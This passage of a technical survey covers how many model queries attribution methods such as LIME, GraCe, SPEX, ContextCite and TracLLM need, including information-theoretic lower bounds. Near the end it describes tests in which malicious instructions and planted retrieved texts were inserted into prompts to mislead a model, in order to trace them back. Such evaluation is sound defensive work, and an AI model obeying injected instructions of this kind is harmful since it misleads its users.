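Arias-Castro, Candès and Davenport (2011) point out in *On the Fundamental Limits of Adaptive Sensing* that $2k$ well-chosen measurements determine the list if the output is exactly linear in the pieces and free of noise. Two different lists with $k$ nonzero scores each can differ in at most $2k$ places, and $2k$ suitable measurements are enough to detect any such difference. But finding the list by trying every possible set of pieces is impractical, since there are about $8 \times 10^{17}$ ways to choose 5 pieces out of 10,000. The other scores are also rarely exactly zero in practice.

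When the other scores are small but not zero, on the order of $k\log(d/k)$ measurements suffice. Indyk and colleagues cite proofs that no method that fixes its measurements in advance can use fewer. For 5 pieces out of 10,000, $k\log_2(d/k)$ is about 55, although the true count includes a constant factor that may be well above 1. Measuring every piece separately would take 10,001 queries.

A common way to find the list without trying every set is the Lasso, a regression that minimizes

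$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(f(x^{(t)}) - v\cdot z_t\bigr)^2 + \lambda\sum_{i=1}^{d}|v_i|.$$

It penalizes the absolute values of the scores, whereas the regression in the LIME formula penalizes their squares. Splitting a score of 1 into two scores of ½ halves the squared penalty but leaves the absolute one unchanged. The squared penalty therefore tends to spread credit over many pieces, while the absolute one lets the regression set most scores to exactly zero.

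Classical proofs use dense random measurements, where each query involves nearly every piece. *STRIDE* (2026) reproduces a proof that on the order of $k\log(d/k)$ queries also suffice when the masks have few ones, provided that any small group of pieces appears in enough different masks.

### GraCe and the double logarithm

*Gradient Compressed Sensing* (Qiu and Tong, 2024) extends the two-query trick to gradients with several large slopes. Its estimator, GraCe, builds on an adaptive algorithm by Indyk and colleagues and needs on the order of $k\log\log(d/k)$ queries.

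1. It shuffles the $d$ inputs and deals them into groups of about $0.7d/k$, so that many of the large slopes end up alone in a group.
2. It divides each group into numbered blocks and gives every input a random sign.
3. It makes two queries per group. The first moves each input by $h$ times its sign, and the second moves it by $h$ times its sign times its block number.
4. The ratio of the two output changes, rounded to a whole number, is the number of the block with the large slope. GraCe drops all the other blocks.
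5. It divides the remaining block more finely than before and repeats the two queries, until one input is left.
6. It measures the slope of each surviving input with a forward difference.

Suppose an input in block 7 has a slope of 2 and $h = 0.001$. By itself, it changes the output by 0.002 in the first query and by 0.014 in the second. The small slopes of the other inputs partly cancel because of their random signs, and might shift these changes to 0.00205 and 0.0143. The ratio is then 6.98, which still rounds to 7.

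Dropping the other blocks also removes most of this disturbance, so GraCe can distinguish more blocks in the next round. The number of blocks starts at 10 and rises to 31, 172 and 2,255, where each number is the previous one raised to the power 1.5 and rounded down. With 10,000 inputs and five large slopes, a group of 1,400 inputs shrinks to 140, then to 5, then to 1. GraCe uses six queries for each of eight groups, one for each final slope and one at $x$, for a total of 57, which matches the worst-case count that Qiu and Tong report. With 100 million inputs, GraCe needs only one more round and 73 queries in total, while forward differences would need 100,000,001.

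The guarantee assumes that the $k$ largest slopes make up a fixed share of the gradient's squared length and that both $L$ and $\beta$ are finite. It also requires the large slope within a group to exceed about 135 times the combined length of the others. That is a strong condition, though the algorithm by Indyk and colleagues needed a factor of about 579,000. Even under these assumptions, Qiu and Tong prove only that the estimate points largely in the direction of the gradient on average. That is enough for an optimizer, but it doesn't guarantee that GraCe has found every large slope.

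Outputs must also be free of noise. If noise shifted the two changes in the example by 0.0005 in opposite directions, to 0.00155 and 0.0148, the ratio would be 9.5, and GraCe would keep block 10 instead of block 7. Qiu and Tong list this sensitivity to noise as a limitation and suggest error-correcting codes as a possible remedy.

Experiments compared GraCe with 12 other optimization methods at equal query budgets. The next table shows how much of the function's starting value remained, so lower is better, for two synthetic functions of 10,000 inputs and one task on a real network graph. ZORO uses compressed sensing with queries fixed in advance at each step, and ZO-BCD applies the same technique to blocks of inputs.

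| Function | Inputs that matter | GraCe | ZORO | ZO-BCD | Single random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to a hidden point | 10 of 10,000 | 0.5% | 51% | 0.7% | 66% |
| Sizes of the largest inputs | 5 of 10,000 | 0.4% | 2.5% | 2.8% | 92% |
| Cutting a link between two nodes | unknown, of 13,225 | 32.4% | 100% | 100% | 41% |

GraCe came close to the minimum of the first function within 1,000 queries, a tenth of the number forward differences need to estimate a single gradient. Its lead on the network task was small, since a Lasso-based method reached 33.8 percent. Qiu and Tong also tested a function in which 2,500 of the 10,000 inputs mattered. With 250,000 queries, GraCe had almost no advantage there, reaching 0.07 percent compared with 0.08 percent for plain forward differences. All these tests measure progress toward a minimum, not the accuracy of the slopes, and none involves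 a neural network.

### The explanation as a message

Karakaya and Ercetin ask how many queries any probing algorithm must make when there is noise. They treat probing as communication over a noisy channel, which they call the query channel. The message is the unknown explanation, which the prober must decode from her masks and the model's answers.

If $k$ of the $d$ pieces matter and every set of $k$ is equally likely, identifying the right set takes

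$$\log_2\binom{d}{k} \approx k\log_2\frac{d}{k}$$

bits of information. Choosing 2 pieces out of 12, for example, means picking one of 66 pairs, which takes 6.04 bits.

Each answer supplies a limited number of bits. Suppose that it is the sum of the scores of the kept pieces plus Gaussian noise with variance $s^2$. It then carries at most

$$\frac12\log_2\left(1 + \frac{V}{s^2}\right)$$

bits about the explanation, where $V$ is the variance of the noise-free answer, given what the prober doesn't yet know. This is half a bit when $V$ equals the noise variance, and 3.3 bits when it is 100 times as large. Karakaya and Ercetin define the capacity $C$ as the largest average number of bits per query that any way of drawing masks can achieve. The rate $R$ is the number of bits to learn divided by the number of queries $T$.

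Their impossibility theorem adapts Wolfowitz's strong converse, a classical result about communication. If $R$ is greater than $C$, the probability of naming the wrong set is at least $1 - e^{-AT}$, where $A$ is a positive constant that depends on the channel. A faster computer or a cleverer regression cannot help. The prober therefore needs at least

$$T > \frac{k}{C}\log_2\frac{d}{k}$$

queries, which is the compressed-sensing count with the noise built into $C$.

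A second theorem covers rates below capacity, with random masks and a decoder that tries every set of $k$ pieces, fits the scores of each set by least squares, and picks the set with the smallest error. As $T$ grows, the probability that this decoder picks the wrong set goes to zero.

If all $d$ pieces may matter, the prober has to learn every score. To specify each one to within $\delta$ on a range from $-B$ to $B$ takes about $d\log_2(B/\delta)$ bits in total, so

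$$T > \frac{d}{C}\log_2\frac{B}{\delta}.$$

With 100 pieces, a precision of 1 percent of $B$ and 3.3 bits per query, this is about 200 queries. For a given capacity, the number grows in proportion to $d$. (In this formula $\delta$ is a precision, not a failure probability.)

The same reasoning applies to yes/no answers. Suppose one of 100 pieces matters, and the model outputs "yes" with probability 0.65 if that piece is present and 0.35 if it is missing. Finding the piece takes 6.6 bits of information, and each answer provides at most 0.066 bits, so the prober needs about 100 calls, or slightly fewer if she accepts a 5 percent chance of error.

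Simple methods need more calls. Halving takes seven steps, and keeping the overall failure probability below 5 percent requires about 61 calls per step, or about 427 in total. Sending random half masks and picking the piece with the largest difference in average answers takes roughly 240 calls. Halving needs more because each decision to discard a half must be almost certainly correct, while the random-mask method combines the evidence from all its calls.

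### How close practical methods come to the limit

Karakaya and Ercetin tested their theory on simulated explanations with 12 pieces, 2 of which mattered. They drew the two scores from a standard normal distribution and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Their program could try every possible pair because there were only 66. They also ran the Lasso and ordinary least squares on the same answers and took the two largest scores as each method's choice.

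They also simulated how much information $T$ answers give about the explanation, and defined a threshold as the smallest $T$ at which this information exceeds the 6 bits to be learned. Near this threshold, the exhaustive search went from mostly failing to mostly succeeding. The Lasso needed more queries, and least squares needed the most because it estimates all 12 scores as if any of them might matter. Between the threshold and the point where the Lasso becomes reliable, the answers contain enough information to identify the right pieces, but the usual regression often misses them.

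However, the threshold is only a minimum, so meeting it does not guarantee success. It counts information about the sizes of the two scores as well as which pieces they belong to. In this setup, the formula allows up to 3.8 bits per answer, so it doesn't exclude success with two queries. Yet two answers cannot identify the two pieces, because many different pairs would fit both answers exactly with suitably chosen scores. The achievability theorem doesn't establish how many queries are enough here, because it describes what happens as $T$ grows without limit.

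### Why GraCe does not break the limit

By the impossibility theorem, even adaptive methods need on the order of $k\log(d/k)$ queries for a fixed capacity. GraCe uses only $k\log\log(d/k)$ because its queries become more informative as the search narrows.

*Lower Bounds for Adaptive Sparse Recovery* (Price and Woodruff, 2012) analyzes a list of $d$ numbers in which one is large and the rest are small. At first, each measurement mixes the large number with the small ones and yields only a few bits of information. Once the prober has narrowed the search, she can leave out most of the small numbers, so the large one is easier to detect. Price and Woodruff prove that a prober who already has $b$ bits can gain at most on the order of $b + 1$ more from the next measurement.

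If each measurement added exactly $b + 1$ bits, her knowledge would grow from 0 to 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31 bits. Finding one entry among a million takes 20 bits, so she would need five measurements instead of 20. The same result shows that she needs at least on the order of $\log\log d$ measurements. GraCe follows this pattern. Its first round picks one of 10 blocks (3.3 bits), while its third can pick one of 172 (7.4 bits), and both take two queries per group.

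In GraCe, the disturbance comes from the small slopes of other inputs, and the outputs are exact. With $s = 0$, the formula puts no upper limit on the bits per answer, so the impossibility theorem doesn't restrict GraCe.

Noise in the answers, by contrast, does not shrink when the prober leaves pieces out. Arias-Castro and colleagues studied this case for measurements of limited total size. With queries fixed in advance, the average squared error after $m$ measurements is at best on the order of $(k/m)\,s^2\log(d/k)$. They proved that adaptive queries cannot push the worst case below the order of $(k/m)\,s^2$, so adapting can remove at most the factor of $\log(d/k)$. In the worst case, the relevant scores are so small that the prober uses up her queries finding them. Adaptive queries can help much more if the scores are large enough to find early.

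Karakaya and Ercetin's proof assumes that each query yields at most $C$ bits of information, whatever the prober has already learned. For adaptive queries, this holds only if narrowing the search cannot raise the information per query above $C$. Such a bound exists when the output is a probability. A quantity between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 0.25, so with noise of $s = 0.005$, an answer carries at most 6.6 bits under any strategy. A yes/no answer carries at most one bit.

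### Choosing the resolution

Finer division means more pieces to choose from, and therefore more bits to learn. Karakaya and Ercetin define the critical resolution as the largest $d$ for which

$$\log_2\binom{d}{k} \le T\,C.$$

How quickly a prober reaches it depends on whether dividing the input more finely also splits the relevant part into more pieces. The table compares an input in which six pieces matter however finely it is divided with one in which 10 percent of the pieces matter. The last two columns are calculated for 800 queries.

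| Pieces | Bits if 6 pieces matter | Bits if 10% matter | Bits per query, 6 pieces | Bits per query, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 26 | 26 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 600 | 46 | 277 | 0.06 | 0.35 |
| 10,000 | 70 | 4,700 | 0.09 | 5.9 |

If the number of relevant pieces stays at six, dividing the input 167 times more finely requires less than three times as many bits. This might apply when someone lengthens a prompt with irrelevant pages. But if the prober cuts a relevant region into smaller pieces, the number of bits grows almost in proportion to $d$. *ProxySPEX* (2025) assumes this kind of growth for language models and therefore scales its number of masks with $n\log_2 n$ for an input of $n$ pieces. It notes that the compressed-sensing bounds don't strictly apply.

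For 10,000 pieces, 5.9 bits per query is hard to reach, because the standard deviation of the noise-free answers would have to be about 58 times that of the noise. An API that returns probabilities with noise of 0.005 could just about reach this if its outputs for different masks had a standard deviation of 0.29. With yes/no answers, the prober would need at least 4,700 queries.

Karakaya and Ercetin illustrate the critical resolution with a photograph of an astronaut. They used a formula instead of a trained model, which sums the brightness inside a rectangle around the face and adds Gaussian noise. With 800 queries, the resulting map showed the face when the photograph was divided into about 60 superpixels, but not when it was divided into about 10,000 pixels.

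With 300 queries, the recovered map correlated strongly with the true one when the input was divided into far fewer than 150 superpixels. The correlation dropped quickly as the number of superpixels approached 150 and then 300, and eventually fell to almost zero.

This drop probably comes more from the regression than from the query channel. The decoder was a ridge regression, which estimates all $d$ scores, and 300 answers cannot determine more than 300 scores without further assumptions. The information limit on the number of pieces may be much higher. If the face covers 10 percent of the picture, identifying its pieces among 300 takes 137 bits, or less than half a bit per query. That rate would exceed the limit only if the noise were stronger than the signal. If the signal variance were 100 times the noise variance, the critical resolution for 300 queries would be about 2,100 pieces.

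A later test with the Lasso is better evidence for the theory, because the correlation fell sharply at about the resolution where the number of bits to learn exceeded the estimated information in the answers. But this test again used a simulated linear model and the same photograph.

The number of bits also depends on what the prober assumes. The figure of 4,700 applies when every set of 1,000 pixels is equally likely, including scattered ones. The relevant region in the experiment was a rectangle, and a grid of 100 by 100 pixels contains only about 25.5 million rectangles. Identifying one of them takes 25 bits, no more than finding 6 superpixels out of 60. A prober who expects compact regions can therefore work at a much finer resolution than the general formula implies. The quadrant search by Teneggi and colleagues also benefits from compact regions, because it makes no further queries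 on areas it has ruled out.

### What happens with a trained classifier

With a real model, finer division can also reduce the information in each answer. Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2024), in *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations*, ran LIME on a photograph that a trained network, ResNet50, classified as a hyena with 99.46 percent probability. They divided the photograph into 50, 100, 150 or 200 superpixels and used 1,000 masked pictures each time. With 50 superpixels, the explanation highlighted particular regions. As the number of superpixels rose, the network's outputs became more uniform, and the regions' scores shrank and differed less.

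The cause is that LIME's random masks nearly always hide about half of the picture. The visible share has a standard deviation of 7 percentage points with 50 superpixels, but only 3.5 points with 200. If the network responds to all the masked pictures in much the same way, the regression has little variation in the output to fit.

Karakaya and Ercetin assume that the total information from $T$ queries stays roughly constant as $d$ grows. In the hyena example that total probably fell, so finer division increased the number of bits to learn while reducing the bits per answer. The explanation faded even though there were still five queries per superpixel, with $d$ far below $T$.

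Rashid and colleagues propose drawing the number of visible superpixels uniformly from zero to all, so that some pictures stay almost intact. They then reweight the answers so that the regression still estimates LIME's original scores. Their example is a single photograph, and the effect depends on the model and the baseline. In another of their pictures, filling the removed superpixels with black gave a much wider range of outputs than filling them with their average color.

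### Interactions and error floors

The query-channel theorems for sparse explanations assume that the output is linear in the pieces apart from noise. To see what happens otherwise, Karakaya and Ercetin simulated answers of the form

$$f(z) = z\cdot\Phi + \alpha\, z^{\mathsf T} Q z,$$

where $\Phi$ is a sparse list of scores, the matrix $Q$ contains the effects of pairs of pieces, and $\alpha$ sets how strong these interactions are. They used fewer queries than pieces and counted how often a regression failed to name exactly the pieces with nonzero scores in $\Phi$.

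With noise and no interactions, the error rate fell from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the noise weakened, and the Lasso reached nearly 0 at a higher noise level than ridge regression did. With interactions and no noise, the error rate of both methods leveled off well above zero, even when the linear part was stronger than the interactions.

Karakaya and Ercetin explain the floor by treating the interactions as additional Gaussian noise, which they describe as a worst case. That assumption gives a lower limit on how much information the answers can convey, but proving impossibility requires an upper limit. The simulation therefore shows only that two linear regressions fail, and another decoder might succeed. Unlike noise, interactions produce the same deviation every time the same mask is used, so a regression with terms for pairs of pieces can fit them.

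For interactions between two pieces, the paired masks of the previous section remove the misfit without any extra terms, because the odd part of the output is exactly linear:

$$\frac{f(z) - f(\mathbf 1 - z)}{2} = (\Phi + \alpha Q\mathbf 1)\cdot z + \text{constant},$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is a list of ones. The scores change, however, because each piece now gets its share of the interactions it takes part in.

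In the three-piece example from the previous section, where pieces 2 and 3 add 0.3 only when both are present, $\Phi$ is (0.6, 0, 0), while the paired masks give (0.6, 0.15, 0.15). By Karakaya and Ercetin's measure, selecting all three pieces counts as an error, even though all three affect the output. The prober can still recover the paired-mask scores with few queries if only a few pieces interact, because the scores remain sparse. If most pieces interact, nearly every score is nonzero, and she again needs about one pair of queries per piece.

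## How many queries does it take to attribute a language model's answer to its prompt?

Words in a prompt often act in combination, so scoring them separately can mislead. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "never fails" in the film review "Her acting never fails to impress". Suppose a model's sentiment score is +1 with both words, −1 with only one of them and 0 with neither (invented numbers). Removing either word alone lowers the score by 2, so the two effects add up to 4, but removing both words lowers it by only 1. The Shapley values, 0.5 for each word, add up to 1, but they don't show that either word alone makes the review look negative.

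A full account needs scores for combinations of pieces. In a prompt with $d$ pieces, the number of sets of $m$ pieces grows in proportion to $d^m$. A prompt with 100 pieces has 4,950 pairs and about 75 million sets of five. A regression with one term for each set is infeasible unless the prober can find the few sets that matter without listing every set.

### Splitting the output into combinations

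The Fourier expansion writes the model's output for a mask $z$ as a sum over all $2^d$ sets of pieces:

$$f(z) = \sum_S F(S)\,(-1)^{n_S(z)},$$

where $n_S(z)$ is the number of pieces in the set $S$ that the mask keeps. Each coefficient $F(S)$ is the average of $(-1)^{n_S(z)} f(z)$ over all masks.

For "never fails", the coefficient is −0.25 for the empty set and for each single word, and 0.75 for the pair. With both words present, the sum is −0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.75 = 1, which matches the output. The squares of all the coefficients except the empty set's add up to the variance of the output over all masks. The pair accounts for 82 percent of it, so the best linear model explains only 18 percent.

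Shapley values follow directly from the coefficients:

$$\phi_i = -2 \sum_{\substack{S \text{ contains } i \\ |S| \text{ odd}}} \frac{F(S)}{|S|}.$$

Only sets of odd size count, so the pair's coefficient, by far the largest in the example, leaves no trace in the Shapley values.

The expansion is also robust to noise, because each coefficient is an average over many answers. The joint effect defined in the first section instead adds and subtracts $2^m$ single outputs for $m$ pieces, so its noise is $2^{m/2}$ times that of one answer, or 5.7 times for five pieces.

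### How SPEX finds the large coefficients

SPEX assumes that only a small number of the $2^d$ coefficients are large. It finds them as follows.

1. It gives every piece a random label of $b$ bits. A set's label is the sum of its members' labels, digit by digit, with 1 + 1 = 0.
2. For each of the $2^b$ possible bit strings, it makes a mask that keeps a piece if the string and the piece's label have an odd number of ones in common. With $b = 8$ this gives 256 masks.
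3. It queries the model on these masks and applies a Fourier transform to the outputs. The result is 256 numbers, one for each label, and each number is the sum of all coefficients whose sets have that label.
4. It repeats the queries with certain pieces flipped, so that kept pieces are removed and removed pieces are kept. A flip reverses the sign of $F(S)$ if $S$ contains an odd number of the flipped pieces.
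5. It uses the pattern of signs to work out which set a large number belongs to, estimates the coefficient, and subtracts it from the other sums that contain it.

Step 3 causes collisions, because a huge number of coefficients share each label. This is harmless if only one of them is large. If 100 large coefficients fall at random into 256 sums, each has a 68 percent chance of being the only large one in its sum. SPEX therefore runs the procedure with $C = 3$ independent sets of labels, which reduces the chance that a large coefficient shares its sum with another large one in all three sets to about 3 percent. SPEX then subtracts the coefficients it has already found, which separates some of the remaining ones.

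The flips in step 4 work like the binary search in the previous section, where each query revealed one digit of the relevant piece's number. Here the answer may be a set of several pieces and some signs may be wrong, so SPEX takes its flips from a BCH code, which is an error-correcting code. The basic decoder always identifies a set if its size plus the number of wrong signs is at most $t$. Kang and colleagues use $t = 5$, so the decoder can identify a set of three pieces even if two signs are wrong. The code needs about $t\log_2 d$ flips.

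The total is therefore about $C\,2^b\,t\log_2 d$ queries. *ProxySPEX* gives a total of roughly 20,000 for 100 pieces, but the settings that Kang and colleagues used take 31,488 for any input with 93 to 215 pieces. That is 3 × 256 masks, each sent once unflipped and once with each of 40 different flips. The total grows slowly with input length, so an input with 1,992 pieces takes 43,008 queries. SPEX fixes all its masks in advance.

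### How much of the output SPEX explains

Kang and colleagues scored each explanation by $R^2$, the share of the variation in the model's output that the explanation predicts on new random masks. They tested DistilBERT, a small text classifier, on film reviews divided into words. They tested Llama-3.2-3B, an open language model from Meta, on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and on DROP, a test of counting and arithmetic on paragraphs. They divided the HotpotQA inputs into sentences and the DROP inputs into words. They gave each method the same masks, from about 16,000 for the shortest inputs to more than 40,000 for the longest.

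| Input | Linear fit (LIME) | Fit with all pairs | SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 32–63 words | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Film reviews, 256–511 words | 0.62 | – | 0.76 |
| Film reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.59 | – | 0.71 |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| HotpotQA, 32–63 sentences | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.53 | – | 0.63 |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
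| DROP, 256–511 words | 0.43 | – | 0.48 |

SPEX beat the linear fit throughout. On inputs short enough to fit a regression on all pairs, however, that regression usually did almost as well, and on HotpotQA prompts with 32 to 63 sentences it did slightly better. SPEX is most useful for longer inputs, where listing all the pairs takes too much computation. Even there it may miss more than half of the variation, as it did for DROP paragraphs of 256 to 511 words.

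Because the test masks remove about half the prompt, an explanation can predict the outputs well and still be wrong about small changes to the full prompt.

The replacement text matters too. Kang and colleagues replace each missing word with a placeholder token. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a similar replacement introduces no artificial signals. That is plausible for DistilBERT, which was trained on text with masked words. Llama was not trained that way, so its response to a prompt full of placeholders may have little to do with the missing words.

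One case study includes a more direct check. Kang and colleagues changed the trolley problem, a well-known moral puzzle, so that the trolley was heading away from the five people on the track and the correct answer was not to pull the lever. GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, got this wrong 92.1 percent of the time, and SPEX found a harmful interaction between the two uses of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever". Llama-3.2-3B was right only 11.8 percent of the time. For this model, SPEX gave negative scores to many words in the last sentence, an irrelevant remark about not having stretched. Removing that sentence raised the model's accuracy to 20.8 percent.

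### Using hierarchy to make fewer calls

*ProxySPEX* reduces the number of calls by assuming that large combinations contain smaller ones that also matter. It measures how often this holds with the direct subset rate. For each set with one of the $k$ largest coefficients, it removes one piece at a time and checks whether the smaller set is also among the largest $k$. The rate is the average fraction that are. Suppose the top four sets are the empty set, {1}, {2} and {1, 3}. Removing one piece from {1, 3} leaves either {1} or {3}, and only {1} is on the list, so {1, 3} scores ½. The other three sets each score 1, so the rate is (1 + 1 + 1 + ½)/4, or 87.5 percent.

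The measured rate was above 80 percent for every $k$ tested. It came from 20 samples of film reviews and captioned pictures, and SPEX ran on them until it explained more than 90 percent of the variation. The models were DistilBERT and CLIP, which rates how well a caption fits a picture. Neither model generates text, so the evidence that generative models respond hierarchically is indirect and comes from *ProxySPEX* also working well on Llama models with up to 8 billion parameters.

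The method sends random half masks and fits boosted trees to the answers. A decision tree first splits the masks on the piece that best separates high outputs from low ones, then splits each group again. Boosting adds many such trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. In the "never fails" example, the output averages 0 when "never" is present and −0.5 when it is missing. This difference is enough for a first split, and a second split on "fails" then reveals the combination. If the output were +1 with both words or neither, and −1 with only one, both averages would be 0 and a first split on either word would not separate high outputs from low ones. Simulations in *ProxySPEX* confirm this weakness, with boosted trees doing poorly on a function made of ten random five-piece combinations with no smaller ones inside them.

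After fitting the trees, *ProxySPEX* calculates their Fourier coefficients exactly and keeps the largest. About 200 were enough to match the accuracy of the full set. For $d$ pieces, *ProxySPEX* makes $\alpha\, d \log_2 d$ calls, with $\alpha$ between 2 and 8. With 256 pieces, that is 4,096 to 16,384 calls, compared with 35,328 for SPEX at its usual settings. On the reviews and captioned pictures, *ProxySPEX* reached the same $R^2$ as SPEX with about a tenth of the calls.

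At these budgets SPEX has little advantage over the Lasso, the sparse linear regression from the previous section. SPEX matched the Lasso's $R^2$ only at the larger values of $\alpha$, whereas the trees had a higher $R^2$ than the Lasso, and the gap widened as the number of calls grew. The Lasso levels off once it has found the separate effects of the pieces. Judging by the linear fits in the table above, this happens at an $R^2$ of roughly 0.6 for long reviews and lower for DROP.

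SPEX and *ProxySPEX* score generated answers using the original text's probability, which many leading APIs no longer return. Yes/no answers are a possible substitute. With 100 pieces and $\alpha = 8$, a prober makes 5,315 calls. The estimate of a pair's average interaction, which is four times its coefficient, then has a standard error of at most 0.027. That is enough to detect an average interaction of 0.14 about 80 percent of the time, even after a Bonferroni correction for all 4,950 pairs. For comparison, "not" and "bad" in the invented restaurant review had an interaction of 0.75, though an interaction may be much weaker on average when half of the surrounding prompt is missing.

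A follow-up, *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026), calculates the interaction scores from the trees without first finding Fourier coefficients. This reduces computation but not the number of queries.

### Do newer models also respond sparsely?

Studies of newer models instead describe the output in terms of AND and OR interactions between pieces of the prompt. An AND interaction contributes only when all of its pieces are present, and an OR interaction contributes when at least one is. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) extracted these interactions for 20 inputs and found that a few were strong and the vast majority were close to zero. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) reports the same pattern for a dozen models, including Qwen3-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Phi-4. These models all have fewer than about 15 billion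 parameters, so they are far smaller than the leading commercial models.

The usual extraction method may exaggerate the sparsity. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) describes how the method splits each output into an AND part and an OR part, choosing the split that minimizes the total strength of the interactions. Some of the near-zero values therefore come from the fit. The method also needs the output for every mask, which takes 1,024 calls for 10 pieces and about a million for 20, so it can't test whether responses to long prompts are sparse. *ProxySPEX* also needs hierarchy, which sparsity doesn't imply.

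*Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (November 2026) calls SPEX highly transferable because it works on any model, but notes that SPEX has been tested on only a handful of datasets and that researchers find complex combinations of words hard to interpret.

### Scoring 98 sentences with 32 calls

Often a prober only wants to know which sentences in a set of documents led to an answer. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) uses the Lasso to give each sentence a score. For each query, it deletes a random half of the sentences and measures the probability $p$ of the original answer. It then fits the scores to $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which suits a linear model better than $p$ because it has no upper or lower limit.

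ContextCite made 32 model calls to attribute an answer about the weather in Antarctica to sentences in a 98-sentence text. Removing each sentence in turn would have taken 99 calls. The same 32 calls can also explain any single statement in the answer, because scoring the full answer gives the probability of every token in it.

The saving depends on only a few sentences being relevant. Cohen-Wang and colleagues counted a sentence as relevant if removing it changed the probability of a statement by a factor of at least two. For Llama-3-8B, the count was usually small even when the text was long, both in news summarization and in question answering. In the Antarctica example, 2 of the 98 sentences mattered. Identifying them takes 12 bits of information, so each of the 32 answers has to provide only about 0.4 bits. The count can miss redundant sentences, because removing one of two sentences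 that state the same fact may change nothing.

ContextCite also assumes that the effects of removing sentences add up. In the Antarctica example, removing both sentences had about the same effect as the two separate removals combined. Questions that combine facts from several documents fit this assumption less well. On HotpotQA prompts with 64 to 127 sentences, the linear fit in the SPEX comparison explained only 53 percent of the variation, though that comparison used a different model and scored answers differently.

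### Searching for the responsible passages

*TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) searches for the $K$ passages that contributed most to an answer and ignores the scores of all the others. It divides the text into more than $K$ groups, estimates each group's Shapley value, keeps the $K$ groups with the highest values, splits each in half, and repeats until each group is a single passage.

With 200 passages and $K = 5$, the first round scores 8 groups of 25 passages. Five more rounds score up to 10 groups each, as the groups shrink from 13 passages to 1. Each random order of the groups takes one call per group, so using one order per round takes at most 58 calls, compared with 200 for one order of all the passages. The number of rounds grows with $\log d$. The prompts also get shorter as TracLLM drops groups.

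Wang and colleagues prove that the search finds all the responsible passages in two situations: when the answer appears only if every one of them is present, and when any one of them is enough to produce it. The proof requires exact Shapley values and a $K$ at least as large as the number of responsible passages. Outside these situations, the search can fail. For example, if one passage makes the answer more likely and another in the same group makes it less likely, the group's score may be close to zero, in which case TracLLM will drop both.

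The main test used Llama-3.1-8B and documents averaging 10,600 to 18,400 words. Wang and colleagues inserted a malicious instruction five times into each document and tested how well each method found the 100-word passages containing it. Precision is the share of reported passages that contained the instruction. Each cell gives one figure for each of the three sets of documents.

| Method | Precision | Seconds |
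|---|---|---|
| Remove one passage at a time | 0.17, 0.21, 0.19 | 192, 464, 182 |
| Shapley values from 5 random orders | 0.68, 0.71, 0.79 | 456, 1,043, 418 |
| ContextCite with 500 masks | 0.72, 0.78, 0.90 | 411, 648, 362 |
| Send each passage alone | 0.94, 0.95, 0.98 | 4, 5, 4 |
| TracLLM | 0.94, 0.96, 0.98 | 404, 645, 359 |

Removing one passage at a time fails because four other copies of the instruction remain in the prompt. Sending each passage alone works almost as well as TracLLM, because each copy can produce the answer by itself, and it takes about a hundredth of the time. It makes about as many calls as removing one passage at a time, but each call contains 100 words instead of a whole document. For long prompts, the number of queries alone is therefore a poor measure of how much computation a method needs.

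In a second test, the model read 50 retrieved texts, some of them planted to cause a wrong answer. TracLLM's precision was slightly higher, at 0.78 to 0.89, compared with 0.75 to 0.87 for sending each text alone. Sending each text alone should do much worse when an answer depends on several texts together. For example, "Alice is taller than Bob" and "Bob is taller than Charlie" imply that Alice is taller than Charlie, but neither does alone.

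### Asking a smaller model instead

In *RoPE-LIME*, Picov and Goru (2026) call the commercial model only once, to get its answer. They then use a smaller open model to measure how likely that answer is when different parts of the prompt are masked. Their tests paired GPT-4o mini with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model.

Picov and Goru use $c\log K$ masks, where $c$ and $K$ both depend on the number of pieces. They describe this as logarithmic in the number of pieces, but in four of the five length groups they tested, the best setting made $c$ equal to the number of sentences, $d$, so the number of masks grows as $d\log d$. With 13 sentences and natural logarithms, that is about 35 calls to the small model, compared with 14 for removing one sentence at a time.

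The extra calls improved the results. On HotpotQA, the F1 score, which combines precision with the share of relevant sentences found, was 0.93 for prompts of two or three sentences and 0.46 for prompts of nine to eleven. Removing one sentence at a time gave 0.85 and 0.27. Picov and Goru chose the best setting for each prompt length using the same examples they report results on, so these figures are probably somewhat high.

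More seriously, the test scored the small model against the sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary. A high score shows that the small model relies on sensible sentences, but not that GPT-4o mini relied on the same ones. If GPT-4o mini had followed a misleading sentence, the small model's attributions might not show it. *AttriBoT* (2024) directly compared substitute models' attributions with the target model's, and found that smaller substitutes matched the target less well.

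### Using larger pieces

A prober can also divide the prompt into fewer pieces. If she treats "never fails" as one piece, removing it lowers the score by exactly 1, and the interaction no longer matters. But she has to know which words belong together before she starts.

In *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2025), Vitale, Nguyen-Nguyen and colleagues automate this step with a method called FeatureSHAP. A language model divides programming instructions into meaningful parts, and a parser does the same for code. In their example, 200 tokens become 8 parts, so exact Shapley values take 256 calls instead of $2^{200}$. In tests with exact values, they limited prompts to 12 parts, so each needed at most 4,096 calls.

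Vitale and colleagues tested FeatureSHAP on GPT-4.1 nano and on Qwen2.5-Coder models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They added a nonsensical sentence to each prompt and kept only the cases in which the model's output stayed exactly the same. FeatureSHAP consistently gave the added sentence a very low score, so it can identify irrelevant text, but this test doesn't establish that it ranks the relevant parts correctly.

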